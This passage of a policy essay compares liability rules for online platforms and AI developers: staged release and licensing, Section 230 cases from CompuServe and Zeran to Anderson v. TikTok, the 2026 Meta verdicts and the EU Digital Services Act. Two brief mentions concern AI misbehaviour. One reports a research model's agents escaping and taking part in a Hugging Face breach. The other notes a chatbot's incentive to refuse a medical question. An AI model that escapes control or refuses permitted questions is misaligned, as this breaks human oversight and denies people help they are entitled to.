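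There is also no agreement on how much predictability is enough. The Red Cross's proposal depends on the word "sufficiently", and the *Statement on Superintelligence* leaves the standard to a future consensus. By contrast, aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that rate by flying, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. They cannot do this for an AI model, because it consists of billions of numbers that have no separate failure rates.

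But aviation regulators have the same trouble with ordinary software, and they require its makers to follow a strict process of design, review and testing instead of asking for its failure rate. A regulator of AI could do the same while it waits for better measurements. Kolt also describes how the programmers' forum Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers because it could not check them one by one and found that they often looked right but were wrong. It did not need an agreed standard of predictability to do this, because people were still there to answer the questions.

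### Bans, licences, staged release and limits by use

A total ban is only one kind of prior restriction. The household agent shows how the alternatives differ.

| Rule | What happens to the household agent | What it does about harms nobody foresaw | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No home may use it | Prevents them all, and the benefits too | May never end |
| Licence | It goes on sale after passing outside tests | Catches some, and lets a regulator withdraw the agent later | Depends on competent and independent examiners |
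| Staged release | A small share of homes use it first | Reveals the frequent ones while few people are exposed | Cannot protect against a single catastrophe |
| Limits by use | It may run the lights but not the stove | Prevents any that would need the stove | Misses dangerous uses that nobody listed |

Staged release works well for moderate harms that recur, but it is unacceptable when the first failure could kill thousands. Suppose again that two million homes want the agent, and that it leaves a stove on once in a million nights. If 1% of the homes try it for 30 nights, the developer is slightly more likely than not to see no failures. If 10% try it, the developer should expect about six failures and is almost certain to see at least one. Releasing it to all two million homes would cause about 60 in the same month. The households in the trial bear a risk for everyone else's benefit, so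 they should know about it and have a working smoke alarm.

Limits based on use match the numbered argument most closely, because they restrict a system only where it could do grave harm. They would not restrict the chatbot that plans dinners, but they could require a person's approval before an agent shuts down a water treatment plant. But like licences for sale and staged release, they apply only to systems that reach customers. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that took part in the Hugging Face breach, so a rule would have had to apply to training or internal testing to cover it.

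Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed rules of that sort in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and lets the government block training it considers too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks has a point that established companies can often afford to comply with rules that would put a smaller rival out of business, but these rules would apply first to Anthropic and its largest competitors.

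The harder problem is that an official who blocks a training run has to judge a model that does not exist yet. The best evidence would be how the developer's previous models behaved and what its staff did about it. In OpenAI's case, an evaluator inside the company in early July 2026 could have seen the agents' earlier escapes and the plan to restart the tests.

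## Why the law first excused online platforms

In the 1990s, online services said they could not read everything their users posted, an argument similar to the AI developers'. American law came to protect these services, but their inability to monitor posts was only one of the reasons, and it was seldom enough by itself. The argument goes back to a criminal case about a bookshop.

### The bookseller who had not read the book

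Los Angeles once made it a crime to keep an obscene book in any shop that sold books. In 1956 a court sentenced Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old bookseller, to 30 days in jail for selling a pulp novel called *Sweeter Than Life*. Smith had never read the book, according to MTSU's online reference entry *Smith v. California*. California's courts thought this did not matter, because the ordinance did not require a seller to know what was in the book.

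In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who could go to jail for any book in his shop would stock only the ones he had inspected. Nobody can inspect very many, so lawful books would disappear from the shelves along with the obscene ones. Brennan quoted a New Zealand judgment that called it unreasonable to demand "so near an approach to omniscience" from a bookseller.

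The city's lawyers had compared the ordinance to food laws, under which a shopkeeper who sells contaminated food can be guilty however careful he was. Brennan agreed that the Constitution allows the law to disregard a food seller's ignorance. He treated books differently because the Constitution protects speech, not because books are harder to check. The law may punish a grocer even though he can't see inside a sealed tin. The bookseller's inability to read everything therefore mattered only because punishing him for books he hadn't read would have kept lawful books from the public.

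The decision did not excuse every bookseller who avoided learning what his books contained. Brennan pointed out that a prosecutor can prove from the circumstances that a seller knew what was in a book, even if the seller denies it. He also left open whether a state might sometimes require a bookseller to investigate, or to explain why he had not.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

The same question came up for online services in cases about defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Under American law, a publisher such as a newspaper could traditionally be liable for a defamatory statement even if it did not know it had printed it, but a distributor such as a bookshop or library was liable only if it knew of the statement or had reason to know.

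*Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), from the Southern District of New York, concerned Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. CompuServe, an early online service, carried it in a forum that another company managed. The newsletter's publisher allegedly called a rival a "new start-up scam" in Rumorville, and the rival sued both the publisher and CompuServe. CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before subscribers could see it, and said it had received no complaints.

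Judge Peter Leisure treated CompuServe as a distributor and ruled in its favour. He wrote that it would be "no more feasible" for CompuServe to examine every publication than for any other distributor. *The CompuServe Case* (1992), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reproduces this passage and traces his reasoning to the Los Angeles bookseller's case. The ruling protected CompuServe only while it did not know about the offending material. CompuServe might have lost if the rival had complained first and it had ignored the complaint.

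Prodigy, another online service, fared worse in court. It advertised itself as suitable for families, used software to screen messages for offensive language, and had "Board Leaders" who could delete messages that broke its guidelines. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused a brokerage firm, Stratton Oakmont, and its president of criminal fraud. The firm sued Prodigy. According to the judgment, reproduced in Computer underground Digest (1995), Prodigy argued that users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand.

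In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher. Justice Stuart Ain agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops. But Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to control what people posted, and he thought it should accept the greater liability that came with it. He doubted that his ruling would make other services stop moderating, because customers who wanted a family service would presumably pay enough to cover the risk.

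Prodigy's argument about volume was weaker than it sounds. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each message can read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so 21 reviewers could have read all 60,000 in a day. Judging the messages was harder. To know whether the accusation against Stratton Oakmont was defamatory, a reviewer would have had to know whether the firm was committing fraud. Its president, Daniel Porush, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 1999. No court decided whether the accusation about this share offering was true, because the firm agreed to drop its $200 million suit in October 1995, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). But a cautious reviewer who deleted the message might well have removed a useful warning.

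Together, the two rulings gave online services a strange incentive not to check what their users posted. CompuServe examined nothing and escaped liability, while Prodigy tried to remove offensive messages and became responsible for the ones it missed. A lawyer advising a new service in the summer of 1995 would have had good reason to recommend against moderation.

### Section 230 and the hoax about Kenneth Zeran

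Congress passed Section 230 the following year, partly to undo the Prodigy ruling, as the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* explains. The section appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, and it contains two main protections:

- Courts may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.
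- A service is not liable for removing material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

Neither protection mentions the number of posts or the difficulty of reading them. Section 230 covers only information from another person or company, so people remain liable for what they write themselves. Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as a provider of it, which matters in the dispute over whether the section covers chatbots. The section does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and Congress added an exception for some sex-trafficking claims in 2018.

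The section does not specify what happens when a service knows about a harmful post and leaves it up. The Fourth Circuit faced that question in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). On 25 April 1995, six days after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were told to ring "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the advertisement. He could not change the number because he ran his business from home. More advertisements followed, and by 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. A radio announcer in Oklahoma City then read out the first advertisement and urged listeners to ring him, which led to death threats.

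Zeran had called AOL on the first day and repeatedly after that. He argued that Section 230 protected services only from liability as publishers, so AOL could still be liable as a distributor that knew about the posts. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, writing for the appeals court, rejected this argument. He reasoned that defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher, and that a service that has to decide whether to remove a post is doing a publisher's job.

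Wilkinson's practical argument was that if a service could be liable for a post after a complaint, it would have to investigate each complaint, decide whether the post was defamatory, and choose on the spot whether to risk leaving it up. A print publisher might manage this, but "the sheer number of postings" on an online service would create "an impossible burden". A service could also be liable for keeping a post but not for deleting one, so it would tend to delete whatever drew a complaint, and anyone who disliked a post could easily complain. A service that looked for harmful posts would learn about more of them, which would expose it to more lawsuits. Wilkinson concluded that liability after a complaint would defeat the purposes of Section 230, and most American courts followed him.

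### A billion posts a day

Suppose people post a billion messages a day on a large platform and a filter judges 99.9% of them correctly. The filter still makes a million mistakes a day. Suppose also that one message in a thousand is unlawful, and that the filter is equally accurate on lawful and unlawful messages.

| | Posts a day | Correctly judged | Wrongly judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 1,000,000 | 999,000 removed | 1,000 left up |
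| Lawful | 999,000,000 | 998,001,000 left up | 999,000 removed |

Half of the posts that the filter removes are lawful. If the platform had to pay for each of the 1,000 unlawful posts the filter missed, but nothing for the lawful posts it removed, the platform would make the filter stricter. Halving the misses could save the company a lot of money, even if the stricter filter removed another million lawful posts a day.

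Human reviewers could not do the job instead, because reading every post at ten seconds each would take about 350,000 people working every day. So no platform of this size can prevent every unlawful post, and a rule that made it pay for each one would in practice impose strict liability.

This shows why a platform can't catch everything by screening. Zeran wanted AOL to screen for further advertisements like the first, but he also wanted it to promptly remove the ones he had reported. That is much easier, because the work depends on the number of complaints instead of the number of posts. If one post in 10,000 draws a complaint, the platform receives 100,000 complaints a day. At ten minutes each, about 2,100 reviewers could handle them, and the largest platforms have employed more moderators than that. Ten minutes would be plenty to check an advertisement that gives a stranger's telephone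 number, though not to find out whether a brokerage firm is committing fraud. Scale is therefore a strong objection to liability for every unlawful post, but a much weaker one to liability for ignoring a clear complaint. Wilkinson's point about deletion is a better defence of his decision, because a platform could afford the reviewers and still find it cheaper to delete whatever is reported.

### Four reasons for protecting platforms

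Judges, legislators and campaigners gave four main reasons for protecting platforms, and only scale is about what a platform is able to do.

Another reason is that someone else committed the wrong. An unknown person, not AOL, wrote the advertisements about Zeran. EFF's *Section 230* (2025) describes the law as embodying the principle that people are responsible for their own statements and actions. This reason would protect even a tiny forum whose owner reads every message. It is weaker when nobody can find the person responsible. Zeran never sued the writer of the advertisements, and he said that AOL's poor records had made the writer impossible to identify.

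A separate concern, which goes back to the Los Angeles bookseller, is that liability could lead platforms to remove lawful posts. A platform earns very little from any one post but could lose far more in a lawsuit over it. Readers who would benefit from the post pay nothing for it, so the platform has little reason to take the risk for them. Ramakrishnan's chatbot had the same reason to refuse a question about medicine. Better filters would reduce the problem but not end it, because even a company that understood every post perfectly could not be sure how a jury would judge a borderline accusation.

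Some evidence from copyright law supports Wilkinson's worry that people would send a great many doubtful complaints. Since 1998, American law has protected online services that promptly take down material after a copyright owner objects. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a large sample of automated requests, most of them to Google's search engine, and found that nearly a third were of questionable validity. They studied the requests, so their finding doesn't show how many lawful pages were removed.

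Congress also wanted to stop the law from punishing moderation. The Prodigy ruling had made it risky for services to look for harmful posts, much as Rane and Ramakrishnan fear that liability may make it risky for AI developers to look for dangerous behaviour. The law can remove that risk in two opposite ways. In the *Beshada* asbestos case, New Jersey's highest court made manufacturers liable whether or not they knew of the danger, so they could not avoid liability by staying ignorant. Section 230 instead protected services even if they knew about harmful posts, so looking for them no longer added legal risk. Only the New Jersey approach gives a company a financial reason to look, since Section 230 allows services to moderate well but doesn't require them to.

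### Europe's rule about knowledge

The European Union gave more weight to what a service knew. Under its E-Commerce Directive, adopted in 2000, a company that stored material for its users was not liable for that material if it did not know the material was illegal. It could also lose its protection against claims for damages if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knew, it kept its protection only if it promptly removed the material or blocked access to it.

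The directive also barred governments from requiring such companies to monitor everything they stored, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. Courts could still order a company to end or prevent a particular infringement. Together these rules excused companies because they could not read everything, but only until somebody pointed to a specific post.

Under the European rule, AOL would have had to remove the first advertisement promptly after Zeran's call or lose its protection. It would not have had to search for the later ones before anyone reported them, unless a court ordered it to. Even without protection, AOL would have been liable only if national law made it liable, because the directive created no right to damages.

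The European rule protected hosts more than negligence law protects AI developers. A developer loses its excuse if a reasonable company would have run the test that revealed the danger, whereas a host did not have to search for unlawful posts. However, the rule gave hosts the incentive that worried Wilkinson, which was to delete lawful posts after a complaint, since doing so usually risked only annoying a user.

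### General knowledge and the Istanbul attack

In January 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US law that allows victims to sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to an act of international terrorism. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their services to recruit members and raise money but had done too little to stop it, and that their algorithms recommended ISIS's posts to likely sympathisers.

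In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. To be liable for helping a wrongdoer, a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was posting on their services, but conceded that the companies had tried to remove some of its accounts and posts after learning of them. The family did not connect ISIS's use of the platforms to the nightclub attack, or claim that the gunman had used them to plan it or that the companies had treated ISIS differently from other users. When the connection to an attack is so remote, plaintiffs need strong evidence that the defendant meant to help, and the family had none. The family also could not identify any duty to cut off customers who turn out to be using a service for crime. The justices compared the platforms to email and mobile phones, which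 criminals also use.

The Court did not hold the companies' failure to inspect posts against them. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, it observed that the platforms "appear to transmit most content without inspecting it" and treated this as a sign that they had not singled out ISIS for help. CompuServe had similarly benefited from its distance from the newsletter.

The Court reached this result without relying on Section 230, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) notes. Platforms would therefore have some protection even if Congress repealed the section. The decision also supports Sacks's comparison with Excel, at least where a criminal deliberately misuses a general-purpose product.

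Even after this decision, general knowledge of a danger may sometimes be enough for liability. In the English hepatitis C case, the blood authority's defence failed because it knew that some bags were infected, even though it could not identify them. Twitter similarly knew that some of its users were terrorists but not which of them would attack. The main difference is that the blood authority supplied the infected blood itself, while a gunman carried out the attack in Istanbul. The claims also differed, since the patients had to show that the product was defective and Alassaf's family had to show that the companies had knowingly helped a killer.

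### Critics and defenders

The law professor Danielle Citron and the legal writer Benjamin Wittes made the best-known case for narrowing the protection in *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017). Congress had put the protection under a heading about "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening, which suggests it meant to protect services that try to remove harmful material. Citron and Wittes objected that courts had also protected "Bad Samaritans", such as sites that encourage users to post intimate pictures of people without their consent. They proposed protecting a service only if it takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses.

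Citron and Wittes's proposal deals with scale quite well. A platform would need to show that it had a sensible way of handling abuse, such as a working complaints process, but it would not have to catch every unlawful post, because no reasonable system could. Under this rule, AOL might have kept its protection by closing the account behind the advertisements and watching for Zeran's telephone number. Citron and Wittes also answered the argument about speech by pointing out that harassment silences people too, since many victims stop posting or leave the internet.

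Other critics focus on how courts have read the section. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that Wilkinson found a broad aim of promoting free speech in a law that Congress wrote to encourage screening. Rozenshtein (2023), in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*, also thinks many of the dominant interpretations differ substantially from what Congress intended, and Justice Clarence Thomas has expressed a similar view. These critics have a good point about Zeran's case, because Congress could easily have wanted to protect moderation without protecting a service that ignores repeated complaints. But Wilkinson was right that the section's stated aims include keeping the internet free of government regulation, so the text partly supports both sides.

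Defenders of the law reply that a jury would have to decide what counts as "reasonable steps", and that a small website could go bankrupt before it did. The present rule lets courts dismiss many cases early. In its brief in the Istanbul case, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, argued that broader liability would lead platforms to ban all discussion of controversial subjects such as terrorism, even when it is lawful. ITIF's *Overview of Section 230* (2021), from a technology policy think tank, adds that services remain liable for federal crimes, copyright violations and sex trafficking.

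The argument about cost is persuasive for a small forum with one volunteer moderator, and Congress could address it by exempting small services or defining in advance what counts as reasonable. It is much less persuasive for a site that invites abuse, because such a site isn't struggling with the volume of posts and does no moderation that liability could discourage. ITIF's exceptions would not have helped Zeran either. Nobody had infringed his copyright, and although federal prosecutors could still have charged the person who posted his number, they would first have had to identify that person.

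## How courts and legislatures narrowed the platforms' protection

In about 2021, American plaintiffs began to win arguments about platforms' design decisions, such as whether videos start automatically, how often an app sends notifications to a child's phone and which posts it recommends. A company gains little by replying that it cannot monitor a billion posts a day, because it knows which features it has built without monitoring any. It can still argue that it did not foresee how those features would affect people, but that defence is weak if its own staff had written about the danger.

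### Snapchat's speed filter

In May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off a road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Minutes earlier, one of the passengers had opened Snapchat, an app for sharing photos and videos, and used its Speed Filter, which added the user's speed to a picture. Snapchat gave out trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would earn one. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker, for negligent design.

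A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. The parents appealed, and the Ninth Circuit revived their claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Judge Kim Wardlaw reasoned that a publisher reviews material and decides whether to print it, while a manufacturer has a duty not to design a product that poses an unreasonable risk of injury. Snap could have met that duty without altering anything its users posted, for example by blocking the filter in a fast-moving car. The parents were suing over "the predictable consequences" of Snap's own design. Section 230 would still have barred them from suing Snap for showing the young men their friends' pictures of speeding, because that claim would have been about other people's posts.

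The parents also alleged that Snap had plenty of warning. Journalists had written about the filter, campaigners had started a petition, and before the crash there had been at least three accidents linked to it and another lawsuit. Snap had told users not to use the filter while driving, but the parents said the warning had not worked. The appeals court decided only that Section 230 did not block the claim, so the parents still had to prove that the filter had caused the crash. Snap removed the filter a few weeks after the ruling.

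Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, wrote in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* (2021) that the decision might mean Section 230 never applies to claims about defective design. He thought it more likely that the section still applies when the alleged defect results in harmful posts by users, which would cover most lawsuits. EFF also reads the decision narrowly. The difference matters a great deal for recommendation systems, which need users' posts to work, but hardly mattered for the speed filter, which was dangerous even if nobody saw the picture.

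### Who is speaking when an algorithm recommends a video

TikTok's "For You" page is a stream of videos that an algorithm picks for each user. When Nylah Anderson was ten, it showed her videos of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves until they fainted. Nylah tried the challenge and died, and her mother sued TikTok.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit allowed the claims about the algorithm to go ahead. Judge Patty Shwartz relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided two months earlier, in which the Supreme Court had said that a platform engages in its own protected speech when it selects and arranges posts according to its editorial judgments. She concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's speech, so Section 230 did not protect it, because the section covers only information that someone else provides. The result might have been different if Nylah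 had found the video by searching for it.

TikTok's algorithm, not an employee, chose that video for Nylah, using data about her age, her behaviour on the app and other things. The court still treated the choice as TikTok's. Losing immunity did not make TikTok liable, so the ruling is less harsh than it sounds for a company that cannot predict each of its algorithm's choices. Nylah's mother still had to prove negligence or a defect, and TikTok could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Her allegations on that point were strong. She said TikTok knew that the challenge was spreading, that its algorithm was sending the videos to children, and that several children had already died.

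Judge Paul Matey, who wrote separately, relied on that alleged knowledge. He would protect TikTok for hosting the videos but not for distributing and recommending ones it knew could be harmful. His approach would bring back much of the old rule for booksellers, which the court in Kenneth Zeran's case had refused to apply to online services.

Under Shwartz's reasoning, a platform that fed people whatever they clicked on might keep its protection, while one that used its own judgment to demote violent videos might lose it, because the Supreme Court had not decided whether an algorithm that responds only to what users do online counts as a platform's speech. The Prodigy ruling created much the same incentive against moderating in 1995. McBrien (2024), writing for the privacy group EPIC in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, supports the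 result but not the court's reasoning. Other critics, quoted in MediaPost's *Court Narrows Section 230, Revives Suit Against TikTok Over Algorithms*, say the decision destroys Section 230 in the states where it applies, because practically every service uses algorithms to arrange posts.

About five months later, the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025). In 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. The daughter of Clementa Pinckney, the church's pastor, alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise Roof by feeding him extremist posts, because divisive material keeps people on the site. The court upheld the dismissal of her case. Judge Barbara Keenan compared Facebook to a newspaper whose editors put the stories they expect to sell on the front page. Keenan reasoned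 that the daughter could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one kind of post over another, so the design claim was really about content. She thought that only Congress could change the law on this point.

As Meta (2025) pointed out to the Supreme Court, the judges had also found that the claim would fail even without Section 230. In South Carolina, legal cause depends on foreseeability, and the daughter had not alleged how much time Roof spent on Facebook or how his use of it had led to the murders. Judge Allison Rushing, who partly dissented, agreed about the posts but not about messages such as "Groups You Should Join". Facebook writes those words itself, so she would have let the claim about them continue.

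The Supreme Court declined to hear the Charleston case in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). Goldman notes in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* that TikTok had abandoned its own appeal to the Court. The law on recommendations therefore differs between federal courts in Pennsylvania and South Carolina.

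Wardlaw's reasoning suggests the clearest test, which is whether the company could have removed the danger without knowing what any post contained. Snap could have. TikTok could not have stopped recommending the Blackout Challenge without identifying the videos, which supports Keenan's view that such claims concern content. But TikTok had allegedly been told about the deaths, and a company that knows which videos are killing children can't plausibly use the number of other videos it has to check as an excuse. Matey's reasoning deals with that situation better than Shwartz's.

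### The Los Angeles verdict

Thousands of young people, parents, schools and states have sued social media companies in the United States. Courts often handle large numbers of similar claims by trying a few first, as "bellwethers", to help both sides judge what the rest are worth. The first individual plaintiff to reach a jury was a 20-year-old Californian, called K.G.M. by the court and Kaley by her lawyers. She had started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram, which Meta owns, at nine. She said the apps' features had made her use them compulsively and had worsened her depression, anxiety and distress about her body. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

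Kaley's lawyers focused on features that work the same way whatever a user is looking at. An endless feed removes the natural point where a person might stop. Autoplay starts the next video before the viewer decides to watch it, and notifications bring people back after they have left. She also complained about filters that alter a user's face. Because of Section 230, Judge Carolyn Kuhl told the jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

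The jurors had to answer the same questions about each company:

- Was it negligent in designing or operating its platform, and was that negligence a substantial factor in harming Kaley?
- Did it know, or should it have known, that the platform was dangerous when a child used it in a foreseeable way?
- Did it fail to give an adequate warning that a reasonable company would have given, and was that failure a substantial factor in the harm?
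- Did it act with malice, oppression or fraud, which California law requires for punitive damages?

The question about danger covers companies that didn't know about the danger as well as those that did. The jury could have found against Meta and YouTube without any incriminating documents, if a reasonable company would have discovered the risk.

Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, nevertheless built much of the case on documents. In one exchange, Meta employees compared Instagram to a drug and themselves to pushers. According to a 2018 presentation, if the company wanted to win teenagers, it "must bring them in as tweens". By another document's estimate, about four million people under 13 were using Instagram in 2015, although its rules excluded them. A Meta research project called Myst surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found little connection between parental supervision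 and teenagers' compulsive use of social media. Lanier also showed jurors Google documents that likened some of its products to a casino.

Some of these documents are stronger evidence than others. A joke between colleagues about drugs shows that some employees were uneasy, but not that Instagram harms anyone. The estimate about children under 13 is more damaging because it concerns a fact that Meta could act on. The Myst survey weakens a common argument from the companies that parents can control their children's use, but a survey like this can't show what caused the compulsive use.

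The parties disagreed most about causation. Meta's lawyers argued that Kaley's troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube's lawyers said the service was closer to television than to social media, and that Kaley had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos. Her side replied that she had once spent 16 hours on Instagram in one day, and one of her former therapists testified that her moods depended heavily on what happened online. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, accepted that some people's use was problematic but denied that it was a clinical addiction.

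Research on teenagers in general could not settle whether the apps had harmed Kaley, because the jury had to decide about one person. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. That finding is compatible with serious harm to some teenagers and benefit to others. Kaley had to prove that the apps were a substantial factor, which in California means more than a remote or trivial one. They did not have to be the only cause, or even the main one.

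On 25 March 2026, after about nine days of deliberation, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. This brought Meta's total to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million. Ten of the twelve jurors supported the verdict, one more than California requires.

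Meta answered that teenage mental health is too complex to blame on a single app, and Google said that the verdict reflected a misunderstanding of YouTube. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that the jurors did not find Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credible. This is a reason for caution about what the verdict proves, because a different witness might have led to a different result on the same evidence about design.

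### What Meta told the public in New Mexico

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued under a consumer protection law. His investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual material and approaches the accounts received. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes the case as being about Meta misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram while exposing young users to sexual exploitation and harm to their mental health.

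A claim about misleading statements largely avoids Section 230, because the statements are the company's own. It also makes the defence that a service is too large to police almost irrelevant, since a company can tell the public that it cannot catch every predator. Torrez alleged that Meta had told the public something more reassuring. The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million represents at least 75,000 violations.

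In a later phase of the case, a judge without a jury considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health. He ruled against Meta in August and ordered it to pay an additional $567 million (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). The money is for treatment and prevention programmes (ABC News, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*). The ruling goes further than the jury's verdict because it makes Meta pay to reduce a harm across the whole state, even though scientists still disagree about how much of that harm social media causes.

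New Mexico won a much larger sum in a separate case about privacy. In October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about their data, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that a jury had counted 43,899,720 wilful violations. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219 billion, but the judge reduced it. The debt grows by 15% a year, or more than $10 million a day, until Meta pays.

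### Appeals and settlements

Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl to set aside the Los Angeles verdict or order a new trial, but she refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed within days. California appeals commonly take more than a year. The higher court will probably have to decide whether jurors can separate an endless feed from the posts in it, so the verdict's legal basis is not yet secure.

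Two other cases about harm to young people were settled before a jury could decide them. In August, a federal jury in California was hearing claims by a group of states that Meta had hidden its products' harms to young people. The trial ended in a settlement before Zuckerberg could testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta also agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to Scripps News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (2026). The judge approved the deal, which Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* puts at $17.1 billion for 29 states.

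A second Los Angeles trial was due to open in early November with two teenage plaintiffs, Kadence from Mississippi and Shawna from Illinois. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks beforehand, Meta settled at the end of October, and Snap settled two days before opening statements (Kitson, 2026, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*). The terms are confidential. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) quotes Sarah Gardner, a child-safety campaigner and critic of Snap, who believes the company feared what its internal documents would reveal. She may be right, but companies also settle because trials are expensive and juries are hard to predict.

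Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The last column of the table shows how long Meta took to earn each amount at that rate.

| Outcome in 2026 | Basis | Meta's cost | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March | Negligence and failure to warn | $4.2 million | 37 minutes |
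| New Mexico jury, March | Unfair and misleading practices | $375 million | 2.3 days |
| New Mexico judge, August | Public nuisance | $567 million | 3.4 days |
| Settlement with 29 states, August | None decided | $17.1 billion | 3.4 months |
| New Mexico judge, October | Misleading users about privacy and other matters | $25 billion | 5 months |

Kaley's award alone would not change Meta's behaviour, but Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) reports thousands of similar lawsuits. If 5,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $30 billion. The two largest amounts in the table came from cases brought by states, not by injured individuals, and the largest penalty was for what Meta said about its services.

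### Europe and Britain: a duty to look for risks

American courts act after someone has been hurt, while the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for dangers beforehand. The act has applied to these platforms since 2023. It keeps the older European rules on hosts' knowledge and on monitoring, but adds separate duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

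Each year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design and use of their services, including their recommendation algorithms. The risks include the spread of illegal material and harm to elections, public health and children's well-being. The companies must also do an assessment before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, pay for an independent audit, and let approved researchers study their data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

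This deals well with the problem of scale. A platform can break the law by failing to assess whether its algorithm spreads illegal posts, but not merely because one such post stays up. The failure is a breach even if it injures no one, whereas under negligence law it matters only if it leads to an injury. The obvious weakness is that the company writes the first assessment of its own product.

In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks first, particularly the risk of addiction among children. That August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, without anyone having to prove that it had injured a child.

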